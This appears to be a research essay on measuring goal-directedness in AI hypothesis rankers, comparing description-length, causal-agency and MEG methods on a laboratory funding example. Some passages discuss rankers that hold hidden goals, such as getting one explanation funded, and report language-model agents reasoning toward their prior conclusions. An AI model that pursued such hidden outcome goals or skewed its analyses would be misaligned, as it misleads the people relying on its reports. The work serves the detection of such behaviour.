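Political scientists have the same difficulty with partisan voters. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) shows that, in a natural model of belief, anyone motivated towards a particular conclusion has a fully Bayesian equivalent who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) models motivated reasoners as people who apply Bayes' rule as if they had received one extra signal in favour of what they are motivated to believe.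 For a ranker, the extra signal could equally represent a goal or a fault left over from training.

Some regular ranking errors fit a device more naturally than an agent. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) considers a family of updating rules that includes base-rate neglect, in which people give the prior too little weight. In the earlier example with green and blue urns, a ranker that gave the prior less than about 80% of its proper weight would put the blue urn first, although the green one is more probable. A rule with one adjustable number, the weight on the prior, explains this mistake, and there is no obvious goal that would explain it.

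Comparing a ranker at different sizes can also help explain its departures from Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger language models update more consistently with the rule, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. If a ranker's departures similarly shrink as its designers scale it up, they are more likely to be errors than effects of a goal, though a goal could also become weaker or better hidden.

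### When the goal is shorter

A goal is a shorter description of the network's rankings than an input-output rule when the goal implies different departures in different situations and an observer can work out each departure from the environment.

Suppose 20 laboratories use the ranker, and its input identifies the laboratory. Some laboratories fund whichever explanation comes first. Others assume that the top explanation already has enough support and fund the runner-up. A ranker with the goal of getting A funded would favour A for the first group and B for the second. A device that lists the direction for each laboratory takes 13.9 nats to describe, and every new laboratory adds to the list, while the description of the goal stays the same length. A shorter device would be "look up how this laboratory decides and choose the order that gets A the money", but that rule chooses its output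 by the consequences, so it is nearly the same explanation as the goal.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) gives a real example, although it studied language models that wrote and ran their own analyses, not rankers. The models had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang gave them the same numbers, labelled as data on either COVID-19 vaccination or alcohol. All four models had earlier rated alcohol the more likely cause.

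Yang tested the model GLM-5.2 on two kinds of dataset. In one, the exposure was harmful and a faulty statistical adjustment could hide the harm. In the other, the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment could make it look harmful. When the exposure was harmful, GLM-5.2 based its answer on the faulty adjustment in 72% of the vaccine runs and 40% of the alcohol runs. When the exposure was harmless, it did so in none of the vaccine runs and 20% of the alcohol runs.

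A fixed rule such as "use this adjustment more often for vaccines" doesn't fit both datasets, because the difference changed direction between them. The goal "favour the conclusion you already believe" fits both. Yang considers this pattern suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, but it did not appear in every model. GPT-5.6 Sol never based its answer on the faulty adjustment. A competing input-output rule, "keep analysing until the result agrees with your prior", is about as short as the goal and as hard to classify as Dennett's thermostat.

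Yang could separate the explanations to this extent only by recording the steps of each analysis and reversing the effect of the adjustment. A ranker that answers in one pass outputs no such steps.

### How much the prior decides

The prior weights determine whether a ranker that follows the posterior is classed as an agent or a device. Equal weights are only a starting point. An observer who knew how engineers had trained the ranker might reasonably start at 99 to 1 in favour of a device, and would then need 4.6 nats of evidence for an agent to reach even odds.

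The most general choice of prior, both over goals and over input-output rules, is a Solomonoff prior. It gives each rule the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program for that rule on some reference computer, and goals can be weighted the same way.

This choice weakens the distinction between agents and devices. Orseau and colleagues use the term "interpreter" for a program that takes any goal as input and calculates the best action for it. Adding a goal to an interpreter c bits long gives a device that behaves exactly like the agent with that goal. The device description is therefore at most about c bits longer than the agent description, and observing more behaviour can't increase the agent description's advantage beyond that.

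Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe any fixed policy as pursuing a goal by rewarding the system only for following that policy. They also pair the policy with a planner that ignores rewards, which amounts to describing the system as a device that follows an input-output rule. Both descriptions are close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language.

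If both sides treat errors alike, the gap between the "agent" and "device" explanations of a ranker with fixed answers has a limit in each direction, and these limits depend on the description language rather than the ranker. A language with a built-in command for maximising utility makes goals short to describe, while one with a built-in command for Bayes' rule does the same for the ranker's device. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large.

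They also show that a goal and its exact opposite can have nearly the same length, if the opposite goal is paired with a planner that always chooses the worst action. Describing the 100 correct rankings as the output of a ranker that aims to put the false explanation first, and fails every time, also takes ln 101 = 4.6 nats, because ε can be as high as 1. Limiting ε to values below one half would exclude this absurd description.

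McGregor and colleagues doubt that a method of this type can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, because it assumes that both classes are already well defined. They support this doubt by proving that every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some goal, which means that a deterministic ranker always belongs to both classes.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which penalizes computing time as well as program length. This makes the interpreter argument much weaker, because calculating the best action can take very long. The change would matter for real rankers, which usually can't compute the exact posterior. A device that applies Bayes' rule would have a short program but run extremely slowly, while the trained network runs fast but takes a very long program to write down. The comparison unfairly favors the agent explanation, because it penalizes that explanation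 for specifying the goal but not for working out how to achieve it.

Orseau and colleagues recognise that almost everything might then look like an agent, and suggest increasing the penalty for the goal's length, for example by doubling it. With a doubled penalty, the goal in the example with 100 correct rankings would have to fit into 22 bits instead of 45 to beat the lookup table. If we also penalised the agent explanation for calculating the posterior, the tie with Bayes' rule would probably return.

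In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) use random sampling instead of the lengths. They compare how often a policy appears among randomly drawn policies with how often it appears among near-optimal policies, one found for each randomly drawn reward function. In small simulated worlds, policies built for rewards tended to move to states with many exits, while random policies more often stayed where they were.

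For a ranker whose answers don't affect which question comes next, this ratio is 1 for every policy. A random reward is as likely to favour ranking A first as ranking B first after any test result, so random rewards produce each policy as often as random choice does. Without a goal named in advance, the rankings are therefore no evidence of agency. The agent explanation beat the lookup table earlier only because the list of goals already included ranking the true hypothesis first.

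### Few choices and lucky accidents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that a goal can't shorten a description that is already very short. This applies to the original laboratory, with its single positive or negative result. The ranker has only four non-random policies, so specifying the one it follows takes two bits. Even if naming the goal took no bits and the ranker never made an error, the odds in favour of "agent" could not exceed 4 to 1.

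This objection applies less to realistic rankers. Twenty test results allow about a million policies, and ten explanations can be sorted in 3.6 million orders for each result. A goal could then be a much shorter description of the rankings than a table, though not much shorter than Bayes' rule.

Their other objection is that the method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it can count an accident as a goal. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop anything.

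A ranker that sorts by length is like the rock if A happens to be the longer explanation in all 100 cases. The goal of getting A funded then explains its rankings in 4.6 nats plus however many it takes to name the goal. If the only alternative is a lookup table, the ranker may well count as an agent with a dangerous goal, although it only measures length. Adding "longest first" to the list of devices removes the error, but only if someone has thought of length. Testing the ranker on cases where A is shorter would also expose the error, but those cases may not rule out other coincidences. Kenton and colleagues instead ask whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and the rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

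## Would the ranker change its scores if they affected the world differently?

A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent under the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues, because it would change its prices if they affected its sales differently and it knew about the change.

This definition depends on both the ranker's past rankings and the rankings it would have given if, for example, the laboratory had funded the runner-up. It can therefore classify two rankers with identical records differently.

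### The mouse and the cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of landing on the side it chose and otherwise lands on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time.

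In an ordinary causal graph of this example, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each of these three variables a *mechanism variable*, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be.

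Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, but an agent's policy is an exception. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse will start going left. The graph therefore has an arrow from the cheese's location to the policy. The mouse would also reverse its choice if ice usually made it slip the wrong way, so another arrow goes from the slip probability to the policy.

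Changing a mechanism is different from changing an ordinary variable. Picking up the mouse in one trial and putting it on the left changes its position, but gives it no chance to adapt. If the experimenter instead changes the ice across all trials, that changes a mechanism, and the mouse's new policy can be observed after it has stopped learning. To test for an arrow from one mechanism to another, the experimenter varies the first, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the second responds.

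### Which responses reveal a goal

The mouse wants the cheese for its own sake, but the ice matters to it only because its position decides whether it gets the cheese. To separate these cases, Kenton and colleagues label some arrows *terminal*. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- The mechanism of V still responds when W no longer affects any other ordinary variable.
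- The mechanism of V stops responding when V no longer affects any other ordinary variable.

The arrow from the cheese to the policy meets both conditions. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, and the mouse would stop adapting to the cheese's location if its choice had no effect on where it ended up. The arrow from the ice is not terminal, because the mouse would ignore the ice if the mouse's position made no difference to getting the cheese.

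A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Here the mouse's choice is the decision and getting the cheese is the utility. Terminal arrows also show which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

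- Each agent's decisions can affect its utilities, and separate agents don't share a utility.
- Agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism.
- Agents break ties in a fixed way, so they never switch policy without a reason.
- Terminal arrows point only into the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Trained networks satisfy these conditions only roughly. For example, training rarely finds the exact optimum, so a network may not respond to a small change even if its training rewards a response.

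### Where the thermostat gets its goal

Suppose someone rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so under the definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

The same applies to a network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions for their results. The network's policy is frozen after training and would generally change only if engineers retrained it in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

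### A critic that only predicts

The critic in actor-critic learning, another of the paper's examples, is much like a hypothesis ranker. An actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The chosen action changes the state of the environment, which determines the actual reward R. If Y is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, the critic's training maximises −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is right.

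Although the critic only predicts, it counts as a decision-maker whose utility is minus its squared prediction error. If the environment changes so that an action brings less reward, the critic learns to predict less reward. This response disappears if the state no longer affects the reward, so it is not terminal. The critic's terminal arrow comes from the mechanism of its prediction error. The actor is a separate agent whose utility is the critic's prediction.

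The critic aims only for accuracy, but the actor and critic together steer the environment towards reward. Kenton and colleagues warn that an analyst could miss this by modelling the critic as the only agent. They suggest that a coarser graph with a single reward-maximising agent is also accurate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that this graph is a valid simplification, meaning that interventions on it match interventions on the detailed one.

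A ranker and a laboratory could form a similar pair. If the laboratory asks the ranker which projects are most likely to attract money and then pursues those, the laboratory is steering with the ranker's predictions. Bengio and colleagues accept that in their own design, the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if none of the parts responds to changes elsewhere, combining them cannot produce a non-trivial agent, meaning one whose behaviour differs in at least two situations. The proof requires the simplified model to keep every detail of the combined system's inputs. A frozen ranker and a laboratory with a fixed funding rule therefore don't become an agent when we model them as one system.

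### Five versions of the ranker

Nobody seems to have published this analysis for a hypothesis ranker, but the laboratory example is small enough to work through. The basic graph is still truth → test result → report → funding, but the ranker now reports a probability for A, and the laboratory funds the explanation with the higher probability. The mechanism of the truth is the prior, and the mechanism of the report is the ranker's policy.

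| Version of the ranker | Added to the basic graph | Arrows into the policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | None | Not an agent |
| With training on a proper scoring rule | truth → grade ← report | From the grading (terminal), the test and the prior | Agent with an accuracy goal |
| With training on whether A gets funded | Nothing | From the funding rule (terminal) | Agent with an outcome goal |
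| Frozen, but its input describes how the laboratory will use the report | description → report, on one way of drawing it | None, or from the funding rule (terminal) | Depends on the drawing |
| A formula for the posterior | truth → grade ← report | From the test and the prior, neither terminal | Not an agent |

If the laboratory starts funding the runner-up, the frozen ranker still scores A at 0.8 after a positive result. It would also give A that score if the test changed so that a positive result favoured B. No change in the world alters its policy, so it is not an agent.

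This should not reassure a designer much, because any frozen ranker gets the same verdict as long as we keep its policy fixed in the model. That includes a ranker that always puts A first, even if its engineers trained it to win money for A.

If we include training, the policy is whatever training produces. When trained with the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, the ranker learns to report 0.8 for A after a positive result. If the engineers instead scored the probability given to the false explanation, the retrained ranker would report 0.2 for A.

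This response is terminal because the grade affects nothing else in the graph, and training would not change the policy if every report earned the same grade. The report is therefore a decision with the grade as its utility, just as the critic's prediction is a decision with negative squared error as its utility.

This graph has no arrow from the funding rule, because the grade doesn't depend on who gets the money. Consequence invariance ensures that the arrow is absent. The arrow would appear in the earlier case where the grade depends on what the laboratory declares confirmed, because funding would then be a means to a better grade.

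Suppose the ranker is instead trained with a reward of 1 if the laboratory funds A and 0 otherwise. It learns to give A the higher probability whatever the test result. If the laboratory switched to funding the runner-up, retraining would teach the ranker to give A the lower probability. If the laboratory ignored the report and tossed a coin, the ranker's policy would no longer respond to changes in the coin's odds. The arrow from the funding rule is therefore terminal, and the ranker with its training is an agent that pursues funding for A.

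This analysis can also find preferences too mild to show in the rankings. The earlier ranker that values accuracy plus a 0.5 bonus for funding A follows the evidence exactly when the test is right 80% of the time. At 60%, putting A first after a negative result would be worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, compared with 0.6 for putting B first. The retrained ranker would therefore always put A first, or always put B first if the laboratory also switched to funding the runner-up. The procedure checks for a response under every setting of the other mechanisms, so it would detect this response.

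However, the method can detect only goals that training rewards. A ranker trained on a proper scoring rule might develop a preference for A by accident. Retraining it under a different funding rule would not change that preference systematically, so the graph would have no arrow from the funding rule. Freezing the ranker would not reveal the preference either.

A network whose weights never change can still respond to information about how its report will be used. For example, a ranker might put A first when told that the laboratory funds the top explanation, put B first when told that the laboratory funds the runner-up, and rank them by the evidence when told that nobody will use the report.

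We can draw the graph in two ways. If we include the description as an ordinary variable, the policy is a fixed rule that turns test results and descriptions into reports. Nothing changes that rule, so the ranker is not an agent. If we leave the description out and treat it as the way the ranker learns about the laboratory, the policy is only the rule from test results to reports. This policy changes with the funding rule, but stops doing so when the report has no effect on funding, so the ranker is an agent with an outcome goal.

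The second drawing is closer to how Kenton and colleagues treat people. They count humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if suitably informed about new consequences, and they note that ordinary language makes it easy to inform them. The second drawing is also more useful to a designer, because it shows a goal that the network has without any retraining. In comments on Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper, Tom Everitt, a co-author, suggests calling systems "proper agents" if they are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from evolution, design or training.

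Changing an answer in response to a description is sometimes appropriate. Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to change its answers about the future when a question specifies which prediction people will see, but it should not change its answers about the past. Whether A or B is true was settled before the laboratory read the report, so a description of how the laboratory will use the report should make no difference.

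### The same reports from a formula

A program could also compute the posterior directly by Bayes' rule. Suppose it reads the prior and the test's accuracy from a file that the laboratory keeps up to date. If the test improves from 80% to 90% accuracy, the program reports 0.9 after a positive result instead of 0.8. Its policy changes when the world changes, without any training.

The arrow from the prior comes closest to being terminal. Suppose the test becomes useless and the grade no longer depends on the truth, so that the truth affects nothing else in the graph. If the prior for A then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the program still reports 0.6. But it would also report 0.6 if the report affected neither the grade nor the funding. Because the program responds to the prior even when its report affects nothing, the arrow is not terminal and the program is not an agent.

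A network trained on a loss differs from the formula because its scores affect the loss. If they stopped affecting it, training could not adapt the network's policy. The network therefore counts as an agent, but only if the modeller includes the loss in the graph. If the graph includes only the scores' effect on funding, removing that effect leaves training running. The network then keeps responding to the prior, as the formula does, and does not count as an agent.

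Some frozen networks are more like the formula. The networks that Hülskamp and colleagues studied read a table of known cases along with each question. Given a table in which the test was right 90% of the time, a good network of this kind would, without retraining, report about 0.9 after a positive result. It would report the same number whether or not anyone used it, so adjusting to the table would not make the network an agent.

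The formula and the trained network both output 0.8 after a positive result, but they get different verdicts because their outputs match only while the world stays as it is.

| Change | Formula's report for A | Retrained network's report for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The test becomes 90% accurate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The grade rewards probability given to the false explanation | 0.8 | 0.2 |
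| The test becomes 90% accurate and the report affects nothing | 0.9 | Whatever it was before training |

Two systems that gave the same reports under every possible intervention would get the same verdict on the same graph, because the procedure uses only those reports and the graph, not the systems' internal workings.

The comparison is also slightly unfair, because it includes the network's training but not the program's programmer. The frozen network on its own is not an agent either. A programmer who wanted a high grade would have written a different formula if the grade had rewarded the false explanation, so the formula together with its programmer is an agent. The two systems get the same verdict if we include the creation process for both or for neither.

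Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent differently, which changes whether the formula counts as one. They treat a utility as a function of the variables in the graph, not as a separate variable with its own mechanism. A system is then an agent if it responds optimally for that utility in every situation.

If the utility is the logarithmic score, the formula maximises expected utility whatever the prior, the test or the funding rule, and its reports change with the prior and the test. On this definition, the formula is therefore a non-trivial agent with an accuracy goal. The disagreement is about whether a goal must concern the effects of an output or can concern only the output itself. This matters mainly for accuracy goals, because under either view an outcome goal is about effects.

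### How much the modeller decides

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced MEG, makes the most serious criticism of the causal definition, which is that it leaves open what makes a variable a mechanism. In the paper's version of the mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is before moving. The procedure finds an agent if the cheese's location is a mechanism variable but not if it is an ordinary variable, although both graphs describe essentially the same mouse. The same problem arises for the ranker that reads a description of the laboratory.

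Ryan Carey raised a similar objection in the comments on the summary and doubted that there is an objective answer to what counts as a policy. Everitt replied that repeated interactions provide a natural division. In the paper's example, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward, so its policy in the second round can depend on the reward in the first. Merging the rounds into one graph gives an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy.

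For a ranker, this means a change that lasts through all of training affects a mechanism, while a change to one question affects an ordinary variable. This distinction works well for the trained versions, but it doesn't settle how to treat the version that reads a description, because the modeller still has to choose whether to include the description as a variable.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the verdict is only yes or no. Suppose a new funding rule moved a retrained ranker's report from 0.80 to 0.81. If that response were terminal, it would produce the same arrow as a complete reversal. A designer would want to know the size of the effect, which the arrow does not show.

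They add that the algorithm is theoretical and hard to apply in practice. For a ranker, each check of how training responds would require retraining the network under changed conditions. Everitt considers this almost irrelevant because the work is mainly meant to clarify concepts. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it means a designer can't expect a routine test from it.

Kenton and colleagues say that whether a variable is a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the model includes. Their example is a thermometer, which, like a ranker, only reports. A blueprint determines how the thermometer works, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct.

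- With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility.
- Without the blueprint, the thermometer itself is a decision aimed at correct readings.
- Without the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is its utility.

They see no contradiction here, since each graph leaves out different parts of the same process. Whether a trained ranker counts as an agent can also depend on what the graph includes. If the graph includes the engineers' choice of training method as a variable, that choice can be the decision and the ranker its product. If the graph leaves that choice out, the ranker's report can be the decision.

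For a designer worried about outcome goals, the most dangerous thing to leave out is the funding, because a ranker trained to get A funded is then classified as a non-agent even if its training is included.

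## How goal-directed are its rankings by the maximum entropy measure?

MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy measure, MEG, is how much better than chance we can predict a system's outputs by assuming it optimises a given utility function. Unlike the causal definition, MEG gives a number instead of a yes or no, and it needs no mechanism variables. Because MEG compares the goal only with chance, the goal doesn't have to predict the rankings better than the rule "sort by the posterior" does, which the agents-and-devices comparison requires.

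### The most random policy at each level of success

A utility function predicts behaviour only once we specify how competent the system is and how it chooses between equally good outputs. MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence. For each achievable expected utility, they model the system as the most random policy that gives exactly that utility in expectation, because a less random policy would include patterns that the goal doesn't explain.

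In the laboratory, suppose the utility is 1 when the true explanation comes first and 0 otherwise. A ranker that always puts A first has an expected utility of 0.5, and so does one that tosses a coin. The coin toss is more random, so the measure uses it as the model for an expected utility of 0.5. If we knew only that a ranker had this expected utility, we would have no reason to predict that it favours A.

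Entropy measures the randomness of a policy π, which gives each output d a probability that depends on the input s:

H(π) = −Σ_s P(s) Σ_d π(d | s) ln π(d | s)

To find the policy with the highest entropy at a given expected utility, we add β times the expected utility to the entropy. We then look for the point where small changes to the probabilities, which must still sum to 1 for each input, make no difference to the total. At that point, ln π(d | s) equals β · E[U | d, s] plus a constant that depends only on s. The policy is therefore

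π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is completely random. As β grows, the policy chooses the best output more reliably, and when β is negative, it chooses the worst output most often. In the laboratory, the better supported explanation has an expected utility of 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the model puts the better supported one first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6β)).

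MEG uses the value of β that best predicts what the system actually does, and then subtracts the accuracy of a random guess. For a single decision with n possible outputs, this gives

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ln π_β(d | s)] − ln(1/n)

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1, the best β is ln 2, which makes the model go to the cheese 80% of the time too. The model's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

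If a system makes several decisions, MEG adds up the scores for each of them. The model measures the randomness of each action given only what has already happened. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that this is what "causal" means in *maximum causal entropy*, the method on which MEG is based. The algorithm works backwards from the last decision, valuing each action by its immediate utility plus the utility expected from following the same partly random policy afterwards. It then raises β if the real system gets more utility than the model, and lowers β if the system gets less. Predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so this search can't get stuck at a second-best value.

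Trying every β also keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utility function, as it did in older methods that put the function directly into the exponential formula. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, those methods gave an average log probability of −0.13 with the original utility and −0.018 with the same utility doubled, although doubling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. With MEG, halving β cancels the doubling.

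MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is at least zero and at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, summed over all decisions. A system reaches this maximum if it always takes the uniquely best action or, because β can be negative, if it always takes the uniquely worst one. They suggest giving a system that takes the worst actions a negative score if a high one seems wrong.

### When nobody knows the goal

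If a designer suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know what it is, they can calculate MEG for a class of utility functions. The result is the highest score of any function in the class. The class can be every utility function over a chosen set of *target variables*. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three such functions: one assigns higher utility to getting it, one assigns higher utility to missing it, and one assigns the same utility to both.

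For larger targets, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its weights together with β. This search can miss the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a ranker has no goals, because the search may have failed.

Their own experiments seem to include a small example of this. They used CliffWorld, a 4-row, 10-column grid in which the agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between these two corners, and on 30% of moves the wind pushes the agent one extra square upwards. The agent gets +10 for being in the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

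One experiment extended the goal from one square to two, three and four squares along the top row and down the last column, and measured an optimal policy for each version. The known-utility score uses the real reward, and the unknown-utility score uses the best utility function over positions that the search found.

| Length of goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
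| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With one goal square, the search found no utility function that scored as high as the real reward, which scored 37.8. With larger goals, the known-utility score fell, apart from a slight rise at the end. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to succeed. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goal.

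In the other experiment, the agent took the best action except that, with probability ε, it acted at random.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random. The known-utility score is already surprisingly low at ε = 0.1. This is probably because MEG's model makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was just as likely to step at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

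### How the laboratory's ranker scores for accuracy

Nobody seems to have published a MEG score for a hypothesis ranker, but we can score the laboratory example using only the formula for a single decision. A ranker that always puts the better supported explanation first always takes the one action that is best for accuracy, so it scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two rankings.

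If it instead puts the better supported explanation first 80% of the time, matching the posterior, the best β is about 2.3 and the score is 0.19, the same as for the less reliable mouse. A ranker that always puts A first puts the better supported explanation first half the time and scores 0. One that always puts the less supported explanation first scores 0.69.

These scores depend only on the rankings and what each ranking would earn. A frozen network, a network still in training and a formula for the posterior all score 0.69 if they rank alike, even though the causal definition can classify them differently. MEG has no threshold above which a system counts as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues interpret it as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. On that interpretation, each ranking by a system that follows the evidence gives as much support for a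 goal-directed policy as a choice between two options can.

An error on an easy question lowers the score more than an error on a close one. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a posterior of 0.99 for the better explanation, and half are close, with a posterior of 0.55. A ranker that errs on 10% of each kind scores 0.23. A ranker that errs on none of the easy questions and 20% of the close ones scores 0.44, although it makes the same number of errors overall.

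This sensitivity can reveal a preference that would not show in a perfectly reliable ranker. For example, the ranker that values accuracy but gets a bonus of 0.5 when the laboratory funds A always follows the evidence if it is perfectly reliable. It then scores 0.69 both for plain accuracy and for accuracy plus the bonus. If it is somewhat random, with β = 4, its choices depend on the margin between its options. After a positive result, putting A first is better by 1.1, and the ranker does so 98.8% of the time. After a negative result, putting B first is better by only 0.1, and the ranker does so 59.9% of the time. At this β, it scores 0.18 for plain accuracy and 0.32 for accuracy plus the bonus.

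As in the agents-and-devices comparison, a wrong prior would explain these rankings just as well. In this case, the prior for A would be about 0.77 instead of 0.5. MEG excludes this explanation because it calculates expected utilities from the real probabilities rather than the ranker's.

### Which explanation is true

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function its decisions can't affect. Every policy then earns the same expected utility, so the most random policy that earns it is the uniform one, which predicts the system's decisions no better than chance.

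This applies to the hypothesis ranker, which can't affect whether A or B is true. If the target is only which of them is true, the MEG is zero. This zero follows from the causal graph, whatever the network is like, so it shouldn't reassure a designer. Every other ranker also scores zero for this target, including one that always puts A first to win money for doing so.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a similar problem using the example of a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They accept that MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, but point out that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid. They take this to mean that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, which is different from the mouse not having cheese as a goal.

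To measure an accuracy goal, the utility has to depend on both the truth and the ranking, because the ranker can affect whether the two match.

### Honest rankings that look like favouritism

For an outcome goal, the natural target is which explanation gets funded. As with the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions over this target, which give A more utility, B more, or both the same. None of them depends on the test result, so the model puts A first equally often after either result. The best-fitting model puts A first as often as the ranker does overall.

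If the evidence favours A as often as B, a ranker that follows the evidence puts A first half the time and scores 0 for this target. A ranker that puts A first 90% of the time regardless of the evidence scores 0.37.

Suppose that A is true in 90% of cases and that the test never errs. An honest ranker then also puts A first 90% of the time and also scores 0.37. The two rankers' scores differ once the target includes the test result, because the utility function can then reward funding A after a positive result and B after a negative one. The honest ranker follows this rule perfectly and scores 0.69, while the other ranker still scores 0.37.

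In the table, the evidence is balanced and comes from the original test unless the first column says otherwise.

| Ranker | Truth placed first | Target: funding | Target: funding and test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Follows the evidence 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Reverses the evidence | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always puts A first | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
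| Puts A first 90% of the time regardless | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Follows evidence that favours A in 90% of cases | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The last column doesn't help detect favouritism. Every ranker that always gives the same answer to the same test result scores 0.69 there, including the one that always puts A first. As before, a utility function that can refer to both the input and the output can reward any fixed rule.

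MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the system's own actions out of the target. This works for a robot in a grid, where we can measure a goal about positions without mentioning the moves, but it works less well for a ranker. An accuracy goal is about whether the output matches the truth, so the target has to include the output or something that stands in for it. Replacing the ranking with the funding changes little, because in this laboratory the funding copies the ranking.

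A designer can get a more informative score by leaving the test result out of the target and using questions where the evidence favours A half the time. The honest ranker then scores 0 for funding, and any ranker that puts A first more than half the time scores above 0.

Another possible target pairs the funding with the truth. The utility function still can't refer to the test result directly, so the result matters only through the probability it gives to A. The difference in expected utility between the two rankings is linear in this probability, so the better ranking can change only once as the probability rises. With the finer, 20-result test, a fixed rule reaches the ceiling only if it has a single threshold. A ranker that puts A first whenever A's probability is above 0.4 would score 0.69, and one that made exceptions on four results scattered across the range would score less.

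### Effects further down the line

Rankings can have many consequences after the funding decision, and a designer can't measure them all. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that helps with some of them. If the decision D tells us nothing more about a target T once we know some other variables S, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

The proof assigns each value of S the average utility of the values of T that follow from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility for S as for T, so any model of behaviour available for T is also available for S. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent with a goal for next week must also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow.

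For example, suppose a team gets new equipment if and only if the laboratory funds its explanation. Once we know which explanation the laboratory funded, we learn nothing more about the equipment from the ranking. A ranker that scores 0 for funding therefore scores 0 for the equipment too.

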